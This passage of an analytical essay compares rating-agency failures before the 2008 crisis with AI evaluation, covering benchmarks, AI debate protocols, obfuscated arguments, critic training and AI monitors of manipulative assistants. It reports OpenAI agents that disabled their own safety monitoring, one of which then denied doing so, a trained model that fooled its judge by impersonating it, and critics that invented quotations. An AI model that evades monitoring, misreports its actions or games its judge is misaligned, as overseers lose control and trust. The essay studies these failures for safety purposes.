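Lucas argues that S&P's reputation gave it a strong reason to correct its ratings. But at Moody's, concern for the company's reputation led the CPDO committee to leave ratings it knew were wrong in place. S&P may also have worried about losing other business from the same banks. Lucas replies that the banks had already given up on subprime and could not easily boycott S&P, because many investors required its ratings. This is a good argument that a boycott was unlikely, but S&P's managers may still have feared one. His evidence shows that losing new fees did not lead S&P to correct its old ratings within two years, but it cannot show whether the cause was a lack of skill, restrictive rules or a reluctance to admit mistakes.

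Independent evidence suggests that many people at the agencies did not understand what they were rating. Kolchinsky said that his staff had come from corporate bonds and did not know how mortgage bonds worked. In January 2007 an S&P manager preparing a presentation asked colleagues for a "crash course" on the hidden risks in CDOs of mortgage bonds. Incentives at the agencies also cannot explain why banks kept AAA tranches themselves.

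The agencies' incentives help to explain why the ignorance lasted. Managers decided how many lawyers to hire, whether to buy loan data and whether analysts could improve a model during working hours. They could also protect a demanding analyst or let a client remove him. Pressure from clients probably matters most where staff have discretion, as in the adjustments that Griffin and Tang measured. The low correlation in S&P's model, however, could have misled even an analyst under no pressure. Paying the agencies differently would not have been enough if a lawyer still had less than five days for each deal. More training would have done little to help Michalek, whom Goldman wanted off its deals because he was thorough.

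## Warning signs before the collapse and their counterparts in AI

Buyers could not see the emails in which agency staff doubted their own ratings, but central bankers, journalists and fund managers published other warning signs between January 2005 and the summer of 2007. Some of these described a fault that an outsider could check, while others would have applied equally well to a market that went on to thrive.

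### Central bankers' doubts in January 2005

The Committee on the Global Financial System, which monitors markets for the G10 central bank governors, gave an early warning in *The role of ratings in structured finance* (2005). After interviewing rating agency officials and large investors, its working group concluded that a rating could not fully express the risk of a tranche and that nobody agreed on the best way to model a pool of credit risks. The group warned that extreme events "could have unanticipated systemic consequences".

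The group also reported that some investors doubted whether anyone could accurately assess CDOs of asset-backed securities or CDO-squareds, which later suffered some of the worst losses. The group presented these doubts as reassuring because they suggested that investors avoided what they could not analyse. It did not consider that once the sceptics leave, the remaining buyers are the ones with the fewest doubts, and the sceptics no longer influence the price or the terms.

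Central banks and supervisors could have asked which institutions were still buying these CDOs. The working group recommended only "ongoing central bank awareness". It also thought having issuers pay for ratings created no greater conflict of interest for structured products than for ordinary bonds, since agencies had reputations to protect.

### A hedge that failed in May 2005

The losses that followed the downgrades of General Motors and Ford came largely from one popular trade. *Slices of Risk* (Whitehouse, 2005) gives an example in which an investor insured the riskiest tranche of a pool of corporate debt against its first $10 million of losses, in return for $3.5 million immediately and $500,000 a year. According to the standard Gaussian copula model, buying $20 million of insurance on a safer tranche, for $415,000 a year, would offset any change in the value of this position.

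The hedge was based on the assumption that the outlook for all the companies in the pool would change together, but it worsened sharply for two of them. Within two weeks, the upfront price of insuring the riskiest tranche rose to about $6.5 million. The investor had lost about $3 million on paper, and the hedge had gained far less. GLG Credit Fund lost about 14.5 percent in May, much of it on such bets. Its manager told investors that the market's reaction had been too improbable for the fund's risk model to capture.

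In *Overview*, a review for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Packer and Wooldridge (2005) add that many investors held similar positions and worsened their losses by selling at the same time. Other markets suffered little. Investors had long expected the downgrades, the economy was strong, and hedge funds had borrowed less than in the crisis of 1998.

The episode showed the danger of relying on one model and crowding into one trade, but it was a poor guide to the coming collapse. Investors lost money in May when the correlation implied by market prices fell, whereas senior tranches of ABS CDOs later failed because the true correlation was much higher than the agencies had assumed. Anyone who used the May prices to revise an estimate of correlation would have concluded that senior tranches were safer.

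The quick recovery gave banks and supervisors little reason to ask what a larger shock would do. According to the magazine CFO, many people cited the downgrades as proof that the markets could withstand a major credit event. The BIS disagreed, saying the episode might not reflect how the markets would behave under stress.

In June 2005, two central bank researchers, Ingo Fender and Janet Mitchell, described the limits of ratings in the BIS Quarterly Review. Suppose a thin tranche has a 1 percent chance of losing everything. A large portfolio of bonds that each have a 2 percent chance of default, and repay half after a default, also has an expected loss of 1 percent. But the portfolio can never lose more than half its value, so two investments with the same expected loss can carry very different risks.

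Fender and Mitchell also reported that from 1991 to 2002 Moody's downgraded 19 CDO tranches for every one it upgraded, compared with 2.3 downgrades per upgrade for corporate bonds. They warned supervisors not to rely exclusively on ratings when setting risk limits, and noted that no major shock had yet tested the pricing models. But they thought most market participants probably understood these issues reasonably well. They based this on surveys and interviews in which investors who could not analyse CDOs claimed to avoid them, though investors have little reason to tell a central bank that they do not understand what they own.

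### David Li's caution about his own model

In September 2005 Li told Whitehouse that "very few people understand the essence of the model" and that the greatest danger was believing everything it produced. Darrell Duffie, a Stanford finance professor who advised banks, thought the market had applied the model beyond its appropriate use. Jon Gregory, head of credit derivatives research at Barclays Capital, which Li had joined, called the reliability of correlation modelling "a myth" in an Oneindia article (2006).

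The Federal Reserve Bank of New York was well placed to act, since it had called 14 large banks to a meeting that same week about practices in the credit derivatives market. But the banks already agreed that the model had faults. J.P. Morgan's head of market risk said the bank used many different measures because all of them were flawed. Li said that nobody had a better model yet, so traders had nothing to switch to. Li's warning was also about corporate debt, and an investor who heeded it could have moved into mortgage CDOs instead.

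### Higher interest for the same rating

Throughout these years, structured products usually paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating. Every buyer could see this, and many bought for that reason. MacKenzie quotes a dealer who said that a deal was certain to sell once it paid enough interest for its rating. In the speech *Absence of Fear*, Rodriguez (2007), the head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, points out that international capital rules encouraged such purchases. A bank needed capital of 0.6 percent against a AAA security and 4.8 percent against a BBB one, whether it was a corporate bond or a CDO tranche.

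Buyers might have demanded the extra interest because the ratings were too generous, because the securities could lose money in a slump, or because they were hard to analyse and sell. The extra interest could not show which explanation was correct.

Default records were more informative. Mason's (2007) testimony to Congress, *The Role of Credit Rating Agencies in the Structured Finance Market*, cited Moody's figures for securities rated Baa, its equivalent of BBB. Over five-year periods, 24 percent of the CDO tranches defaulted, compared with 2.2 percent of the corporate bonds. If investors lost half their money in each default, the CDO tranches had to pay about 2.5 percentage points more a year than the bonds just to cover the additional defaults.

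The comparison is imperfect because the CDO figures cover 1993 to 2005, while the bond figures begin in 1983. The CDO record also includes some unusually bad years for corporate debt. Still, a tenfold difference should have led regulators to ask whether a Baa rating meant the same thing for CDOs as for bonds. Mason argues that regulated investors did not want to ask, since a generous rating let them buy securities with higher yields.

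### Asking Fitch about falling house prices

On March 22, 2007, Fitch held a call about the trouble in subprime securities. Rodriguez recounts that a colleague asked what drove the rating model. Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and annual house price growth in the low to middle single digits, as in the previous 50 years. Fitch said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for an extended period, and would break down completely if they fell by 1 to 2 percent for an extended period. The colleague then asked how far up the rating scale the damage from a 2 percent fall would reach, and Fitch said it might reach AA or AAA.

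This is one participant's account, and "damage" could mean downgrades rather than losses. But if losses reached the AA tranches of a mortgage deal, they would already have wiped out the BBB bonds below them, along with any CDO that held little besides such bonds. Anyone on the call who knew how tranches work could have worked this out.

About two years earlier, Rodriguez's firm had noticed defaults rising rapidly in its Alt-A securities, even though the borrowers' average credit score was a respectable 718. It had sold the securities without waiting to learn the cause. In 2007 his colleagues found a subprime bond that a major agency rated A3 and a pricing service valued at face value. When they asked two brokerage firms for a bid, one offered 7 percent of face value and the other declined to bid. The colleagues found several similar cases.

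Joseph Mason, a finance professor, and Joshua Rosner, an investment researcher, published a broader criticism that spring. According to Mortgage Daily, they objected that agencies relied on issuers for data, seldom re-rated tranches and modelled early repayment poorly. LeBow College of Business' *A Mortgage-Bond Power Shift* (2007) adds their argument that the agencies had little reason to refine their ratings, since a lower rating raised costs for the issuers who paid them. Mason and Rosner thought even senior tranches were probably less safe than the agencies claimed.

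Officials could have demanded an explanation, but they had left this work to the rating agencies. A deputy comptroller at the US regulator of national banks said, "We rely on the rating agencies to provide a rating." The head of a working group of state insurance regulators said the regulators had to trust the agencies to find the subprime debt in CDOs. Nineteen days after the Fitch call, S&P rated Vertical, the UBS deal that failed within a year.

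On July 10, S&P's analysts held a call about their mass downgrades, and someone asked why they had not acted sooner. They replied that it takes time to see how deals perform. Mason asked how, in that case, S&P had rated them at the start. The analysts' reply had some merit, because a new pool can be judged by older loans of the same kind, but many of these loans were of new kinds. As late as April 2007, Moody's was not collecting data on whether a loan was an option ARM, a risky adjustable-rate mortgage that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month.

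### Which signs could people have told apart?

These signs fall into four kinds, and they differ in how clearly they pointed to the securities that failed.

| Sign | Kind | Specific to mortgage securities? | Could outsiders check it at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest for the same rating | Unexplained price gap | No | Yes, but it had several explanations |
| Bond valued at 100, with a bid of 7 | Unexplained price gap | Yes | Yes, by asking for bids |
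| Losses of May 2005 | Model that fails outside a narrow range | No | Yes, from market prices |
| Fitch's answers | Model that fails outside a narrow range | Yes | Yes, by asking |
| Cautions from Li and Duffie | Experts disowning a use of their work | No | Only in part |
| S&P's answer in July 2007 | Reviewers who cannot explain a verdict | Yes | Yes, by asking |

After a disaster, it is easy to collect the warnings that proved right and forget the ones that proved wrong. *Credit rollercoaster* (Bartholomew and Stein, 2005) reports that some had predicted an "apocalyptic" fallout from the car makers' downgrades, but confidence returned in early June 2005, stronger than ever. Rodriguez's record is also mixed. In the same speech he warned that the era of cheap oil was over, yet oil sold for less than $30 a barrel in early 2016. Five years after that speech, he was still giving warnings in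 *Caution: Danger Ahead* (2012).

A sign is useful only if it appears more often before failures than at other times. Suppose 5 percent of markets collapse within five years. A sign that precedes 90 percent of collapses, but also appears in half of the markets that survive, raises the probability of collapse from 5 to about 9 percent. If it appears in only 5 percent of the surviving markets, it raises the probability to about 49 percent. Complaints that a model is imperfect and untested are common in new markets, and so is extra interest. For example, AAA tranches of CLOs also paid more than AAA corporate bonds, and none has ever lost principal.

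Fitch's answers were different because they described Fitch's own model, so they did not depend on Rodriguez being a good forecaster. A AAA rating means that repayment is nearly certain. Suppose an investor thought there was only a 5 percent chance of a sustained fall in house prices, and only a 10 percent chance that such a fall would cause losses on a AAA tranche. That scenario alone implies a 0.5 percent chance of losses, about five times what Fitch's scale allows for AAA over five years. An investor who expected prices to keep rising could therefore still have rejected the rating.

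There were also good reasons to think house prices could fall. The New York Fed's *Synopses of Selected Research on Housing, Mortgages, and Foreclosures* explains that average national house prices had almost never fallen in dollar terms, but had often fallen substantially after inflation. High inflation had hidden those falls. If prices drop by 10 percent after inflation over three years, they still rise by 7 percent in dollars when annual inflation is 6 percent. When inflation is 2 percent, they fall by 4.5 percent in dollars, well outside the range that Fitch's model could handle. By 2007 inflation was low, and Rodriguez cited estimates that prices would have to fall by 22 to 45 percent to return to their historical relationships with rents and inflation.

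The Fitch call came too late to prevent most of the losses, since sales of ABS CDOs had already peaked. But a buyer or regulator could have asked the same question in 2004, because it required no information from 2007.

### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

In AI, a benchmark score serves partly as a rating, because it lets buyers compare systems they cannot examine themselves. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on its index of benchmarks. But when Epoch graded them by hand on tasks from its own work, Fable averaged 82 percent and Astra 65 percent. This gap resembles the difference in yield between two bonds with the same rating.

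The gap indicates that the index leaves out something that matters for this work. The index may still be sound for other purposes, since the tasks came from a single research organisation with its own standards. The gap should be easier to explain than CDO yields were, because Epoch can examine each piece of work and see where it lost marks.

Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a developer who lets a model choose between its own research and a person's should expect biased verdicts. The finding does not indicate dishonesty, because a model may sincerely favour the style its training rewarded. It also does not show that models judge badly when a task has a checkable answer. People can measure the bias by grading a sample of the same pairs without knowing who produced which, as long as they can still recognise the better work.

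### Right once, or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

If a model always failed the same questions, the two scores would be equal, so the gap means that some errors appear only on another try or after a small change to the question. For comparison, a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would answer correctly five times in a row 86 percent of the time. An evaluator who checks one answer and approves the system for every similar question will be too confident.

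This weakness is much milder than the one Fitch described, since the models became less reliable but did not break down completely. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so the 14 percent figure does not estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use. Visual perception also accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which limits what the results imply about text or code.

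They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail. Like Li, they are experts warning about the use of a tool from their own field. Li had no better model to offer, but any developer can start reporting consistent accuracy alongside the usual score.

### Behaviour that OpenAI could not explain

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A rising count could reflect worse behaviour, heavier use or better detection, so the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how closely OpenAI watched them. Publishing the cases at least let outsiders examine them, whereas Moody's kept its CPDO coding error from investors for more than a year.

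A few days later OpenAI described two more cases. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied having done so. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the cause was still unknown on October 22.

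This resembles S&P's answer in July 2007, because in both cases the people responsible for a judgment could not fully explain what they saw. It does not show that the agents had a hidden objective, since an agent trying to finish a task may remove anything that slows it down, including a monitor. Either way, the false denial matters because it can mislead reviewers, just as a false report of success can.

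The explanations also predict different behaviour. If over-persistence is the cause, agents should interfere with the monitoring only when it obstructs their work, whereas if they want to avoid observation, some should interfere even when it does not. OpenAI can repeat the same task hundreds of times with a monitor that obstructs the work and with one that does not, an experiment that nobody could run on the housing market. If the agents never interfered with the monitor that did not obstruct them, that would favour over-persistence, provided they did not recognise the test. Until OpenAI has such evidence, a safety argument that depends on the monitoring has to allow for both explanations.

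## Whether an opponent can expose flaws that a judge cannot find

Rodriguez's colleague learned a lot from one question to Fitch, but nobody was paid to ask such questions on buyers' behalf or obliged to act on the answers. An opponent who profits from finding flaws might search harder. Short sellers in the mortgage market had that motive, and AI researchers have proposed creating it by having AI systems argue against each other. Neither arrangement can work if the maker of an artifact can hide a flaw that no opponent could find.

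### Hiding bad assets among good ones

Arora, Barak and colleagues argue in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012, first presented in 2010) that such hiding is possible in principle. They assume that buyers have the right model of defaults and can see what every derivative contains. The seller's only advantage is knowing which assets are "lemons" that look normal but will fail.

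The term comes from economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. If a good car is worth $1,000 and 20 percent of cars are worthless, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $800, and owners of good cars may refuse to sell. Tranching should ease this problem for loans because a few lemons hardly affect a senior tranche. But a seller who creates many derivatives can choose which ones contain the lemons.

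Suppose a seller creates 1,000 derivatives, each backed by 400 loans. Good loans default half the time, independently, and lemons always default. A derivative pays in full unless more than 230 of its loans default, in which case it fails and pays nothing. Without lemons, about one of the 1,000 derivatives fails. Now suppose 6,000 of the 400,000 loans are lemons. About three derivatives fail if the seller spreads the lemons evenly, but about 49 fail if the seller puts 60 lemons into each of 100 derivatives and none into the others.

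Arora and colleagues call the rigged group a booby trap. To find it, buyers would have to examine which derivatives draw on which classes of similar loans. This can be drawn as a row of dots for the derivatives above a row of dots for the classes, with a line from each derivative to every class it draws on. If the seller mixed the loans at random, the lines are spread evenly. If not, some group of derivatives has unusually many lines to some group of classes, which mathematicians call a dense subgraph. The pattern is hard to see because the dots in each group are scattered along their row rather than side by side. If 50 of 1,000 classes are lemons, the number of possible groups of 50 has 85 digits.

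There are faster methods than trying every group, but Arora and colleagues assume that, for certain sizes of graph, no feasible method can tell a random graph from one with a planted dense subgraph. Cryptographers have proposed an encryption scheme based on a similar assumption. Arora and colleagues' assumption is unproven, and better algorithms would weaken their result.

How much a hidden trap costs buyers depends on the contract. With all-or-nothing derivatives like those in the example, it can cost them more than the lemons would have if they had bought the loans directly. Ordinary tranches are safer because each extra default loses only one more loan's worth of money. Even so, if random mixing would reduce the cost of the lemons to 1 percent of what direct buyers would bear, a trap would raise it to about 10 percent, according to the formulas.

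Cordell and colleagues argued that everything about ABS CDOs was public and therefore knowable. This result shows that public information is not necessarily knowable. It explains the crisis itself less well, because the main danger, a shared dependence on house prices, did not need to be hidden.

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman 2019, which first appeared in shorter form in 2011) removes the need to search for dense subgraphs. Checking an arbitrary graph for them may be infeasible, but mathematicians can construct graphs that provably have none. A regulator could require sellers to use such a graph, or honest sellers could adopt one to attract buyers. Sellers would still decide which asset went where, but their choice would hardly matter.

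The construction uses expander graphs. Suppose each asset backs 20 derivatives, so that ten assets have 200 links. In a good expander, any ten assets might be linked to at least 190 different derivatives. At least 180 of those then contain only one of the ten, so a seller with ten lemons cannot concentrate them in a few derivatives. Zuckerman allows all the assets to depend on common factors such as house prices, but assumes that they are otherwise independent and that each backs relatively few of the derivatives. The method limits the harm a seller can do by choosing where to place lemons, but it does not reduce their number or protect buyers from a general slump.

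### Short sellers and the ABX index

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. One side pays a regular premium, and the other covers the loss if the bond defaults. The buyer does not have to own the bond, so an investor can use a swap to bet that the bond will default. In January 2006 dealers launched the ABX, a family of indices that tracked the price of this insurance on bonds from 20 subprime deals, with separate indices for different ratings.

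The ABX for the lowest-rated bonds fell steeply in February 2007, five months before the agencies' mass downgrades. Like the Fitch call a month later, this warning came too late to prevent most of the damage.

Buying insurance on a bond too early was expensive. If the insurance cost 2 percent of the bond's value a year, an investor who bought it three years too soon paid 6 percent before collecting anything. Morgan Stanley's traders lost $9 billion on trades they made to cover premiums like these.

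A shortage of BBB bonds had limited how many CDOs banks could create, and the bets also helped to remove that limit. An ordinary CDO has to buy bonds, but a synthetic CDO sells insurance on bonds and passes the premiums to its investors, who bear the losses if the bonds fail. It needs someone to buy the insurance, and short sellers were eager to. A bet against a BBB bond could therefore become part of a new CDO with its own AAA tranches, and several CDOs could insure the same bond. The steady supply of insurance from CDOs kept it cheap for short sellers, so its price didn't fully reflect their pessimism.

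In the best-known case, the SEC alleged in 2010 that Goldman Sachs had worked with the short seller Paulson to choose particularly bad mortgages for a CDO called Abacus. Arora and colleagues recount in a shorter article with the same title, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that the banks ABN Amro and IKB bought tranches without knowing this and lost almost $1 billion within months. Goldman later settled.

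A short seller also had a reason to stay quiet until it had finished buying insurance, because convincing the agencies would have raised the price. The agencies did not have to respond to market prices, and a falling index showed that some investors were worried but not which assumption in the rating was wrong. Borrowers' missed payments eventually showed that the ratings were wrong, but too late for anyone who had relied on them.

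### The rules of debate

In AI debate, the opponent has to explain the flaw to a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

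Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and leaves out beaches, prices and every other destination. If both debaters choose their best arguments, the judge can reach the right answer after hearing only a small part of the relevant information.

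A mathematical example shows how much this could help a judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. She has to split her claim in two, perhaps into 95 primes up to 500 and 74 above 500. Bob knows that there are only 73 above 500, so he challenges that part, and Alice has to split it in two as well. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers up to a billion, this takes about 30 rounds.

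In general, a judge working alone can answer the questions in P, the class that an efficient procedure can solve. If an AI system supplies an answer with a proof that the judge can check, the judge can also settle questions in the larger class NP. Irving and colleagues prove that debate lets the judge settle questions in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and say that experiments are needed to determine whether in practice "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

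Debate also needs evidence that the debaters cannot fake. Arguing about which side of a coin is up does not help a judge who never sees the coin. In an early experiment, two AI systems debated which digit an image showed by choosing pixels to reveal to a simple judge program. They could not change the pixels. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can locate

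Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges. Their questions came largely from a book of counterintuitive physics puzzles, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In *Debate update*, they reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave the opponent little chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and considered them a serious problem, for which they had no remedy.

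Factoring provides an example. Suppose Alice claims that 39,888,977, which is 7,019 × 5,683, is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that each contains no factor. One of her ten statements is false. A computer would find it at once, but if the number had a thousand digits, no known method would let an ordinary computer find it in a plausible time. A quick test would still show both debaters that the number was not prime, so Bob would know that Alice was wrong without knowing which range to challenge. If she divided each range he chose into ten again, his chance of guessing right three times in a row would be 1 in 1,000.

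The judge cannot rule for Bob just because he says there must be a flaw somewhere, since Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Alice has an advantage like that of the seller with a booby trap, because creating the flaw is much easier than finding it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

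### Requiring robust arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debate so that Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses one part to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Her reward grows with the size of his error, but only if she is right about the direction.

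In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it, so each of Alice's statements has a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice cannot find the factor either, so she cannot do much better than Bob and earns little.

The protocol still has to let Alice win when she is right, which requires assuming that she can answer every part of her own argument and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument with a high ρ is fragile, because small doubts about its parts can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a conclusion.

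| Alice's argument | ρ | Minimum chance that checking one supporting paper exposes a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support it | About 4 | About 1 in 4 |
| 50 of the 99 papers support it | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| It holds only if all 99 papers are right | 99 | 1 in 99 |

The chance in the first row is so high because at least 17 of the 66 papers must be wrong before the majority changes. If Alice's only argument is fragile, she may lose even though her conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because the protocol cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones.

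Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and requires Bob to adapt to a particular Alice. The bound on Bob's work also grows quickly with *q*, the number of parts at each step. It includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier draft's main theorem.

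*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is, and Alice loses at once if the fragility exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob, who does not need to know where the flaw is, picks a part at random, with higher probabilities for the parts that matter most. They repeat the process until a person can judge what is left.

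If a person could judge each of the 66 papers directly, 16 random checks would expose a false conclusion with about 99 percent probability. If it takes three such steps to reach something a person can judge, the chance that one debate exposes the flaw falls to as little as 1 in 64. About 190 debates would then be enough to catch it with 95 percent probability, whereas checking everything would take 99³, or almost a million, judgments.

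Honesty is the best strategy for both sides, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it uses human judgment only through questions and answers. Fragility is therefore a real limit on debate, much as dense subgraphs limit the checking of derivatives. The response also resembles Zuckerman's, since both restrict how the maker can construct an artifact so that the checker no longer has to find flaws in whatever the maker submits.

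These guarantees assume that the human answers at the bottom are right and that everyone agrees on how the parts support the conclusion. If reviewers miss the same error in every paper, checking the papers one at a time will not reveal it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate can handle such correlated evidence at all.

### Debate with real judges

Early experiments gave mixed results, partly because some gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two from 2024. Khan and colleagues asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read, and debate helped because the debaters could point the judge to relevant passages. Kenton and colleagues also tested mathematics, coding and logic problems that judges could see, and found smaller gains over having a single AI adviser argue for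 an answer. Pointing out a passage to a judge who has not read the text is easier than exposing a flaw in something the judge has already examined.

The largest recent test with people is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It used 507 judgments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each, and judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

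Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single adviser, who defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, made no significant difference (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). When groups of judges decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Debate clearly helped people with false beliefs, but it did not make them reliable. The individual results match 38 and then 53 correct answers among 92 judges. With so few judges, the second result, 57.6 percent, is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

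Debate did not consistently help AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, possibly by chance.

Elasky and colleagues help explain why results vary. In their experiment, a stronger model answered programming problems and visual puzzles, and another copy of that model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The table compares this with a version in which only the first model argued. The score gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers.

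| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic was present, treating its view as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. But before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks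 its claims. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

### Training a critic to win

Those experiments used finished models. Training puts more pressure on the judge, because a model can learn from thousands of attempts what the judge will accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the answers and provided the reward, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

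Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic, which the researchers trained at the same time. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when correct answers provided the reward, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the last two. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more in practice than the small gain at the peak, because developers without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

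The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to at most 150 words. They think critics will fool the judge unless the rules prevent it. But a short limit makes subtle errors harder to explain.

Under one version of the instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the answer. It invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Letting the first model reply then brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including when the judge is easy to fool, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them.

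In a separate test, the researchers trained critics using correct answers. A critic rewarded for the accuracy of its own verdicts learned to recognise wrong solutions well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. Finding an error is a different skill from getting a weaker judge to accept it, and the judge's limits can hold back even an honest critic.

### AI critics beside human reviewers

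AI critics may also help people without a formal debate. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 people as they made decisions about hiring, investment, business strategy and access to their files while talking to an AI assistant. Some assistants had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. For half the participants, a second AI system read the conversation and could send them private warnings.

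Assistants with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without the second system and 30.4 percent with it, even though the second system was a weaker model than the assistant. But its warnings also made people less likely to take good advice from honest assistants, by 8.6 percentage points. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the system does more good than harm only when more than about one assistant in five is manipulative. The threshold is lower if following a manipulative assistant is much more harmful than ignoring an honest one, as it may be when the advice would give the assistant access to someone's files.

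False alarms are a problem in scientific review too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, point out that an AI reviewer can miss a serious weakness or make an accusation the evidence does not support, and that these faults need opposite corrections. Asking for more criticism helps with the first but may worsen the second. They propose checking each concern against specific passages and searching separately for anything missing, with an option to defer when the evidence is insufficient.

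AI reviewers can find problems that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One said an AI reviewer had raised a major issue that no human reviewer had. But others called critiques valid or reasonable while admitting that they were not experts in the analysis. Their approval shows that the critiques were plausible, but a well-trained critic would produce plausible critiques whether or not they were right.

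Giving every reviewer the same critique may also remove useful disagreement. In a very small study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who used the same AI critique to rate a paper gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean that the critique was informative, or that all four people considered only the issues it raised. The AI system rated its own critique 8 and found nothing wrong with it.

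### What an opponent needs

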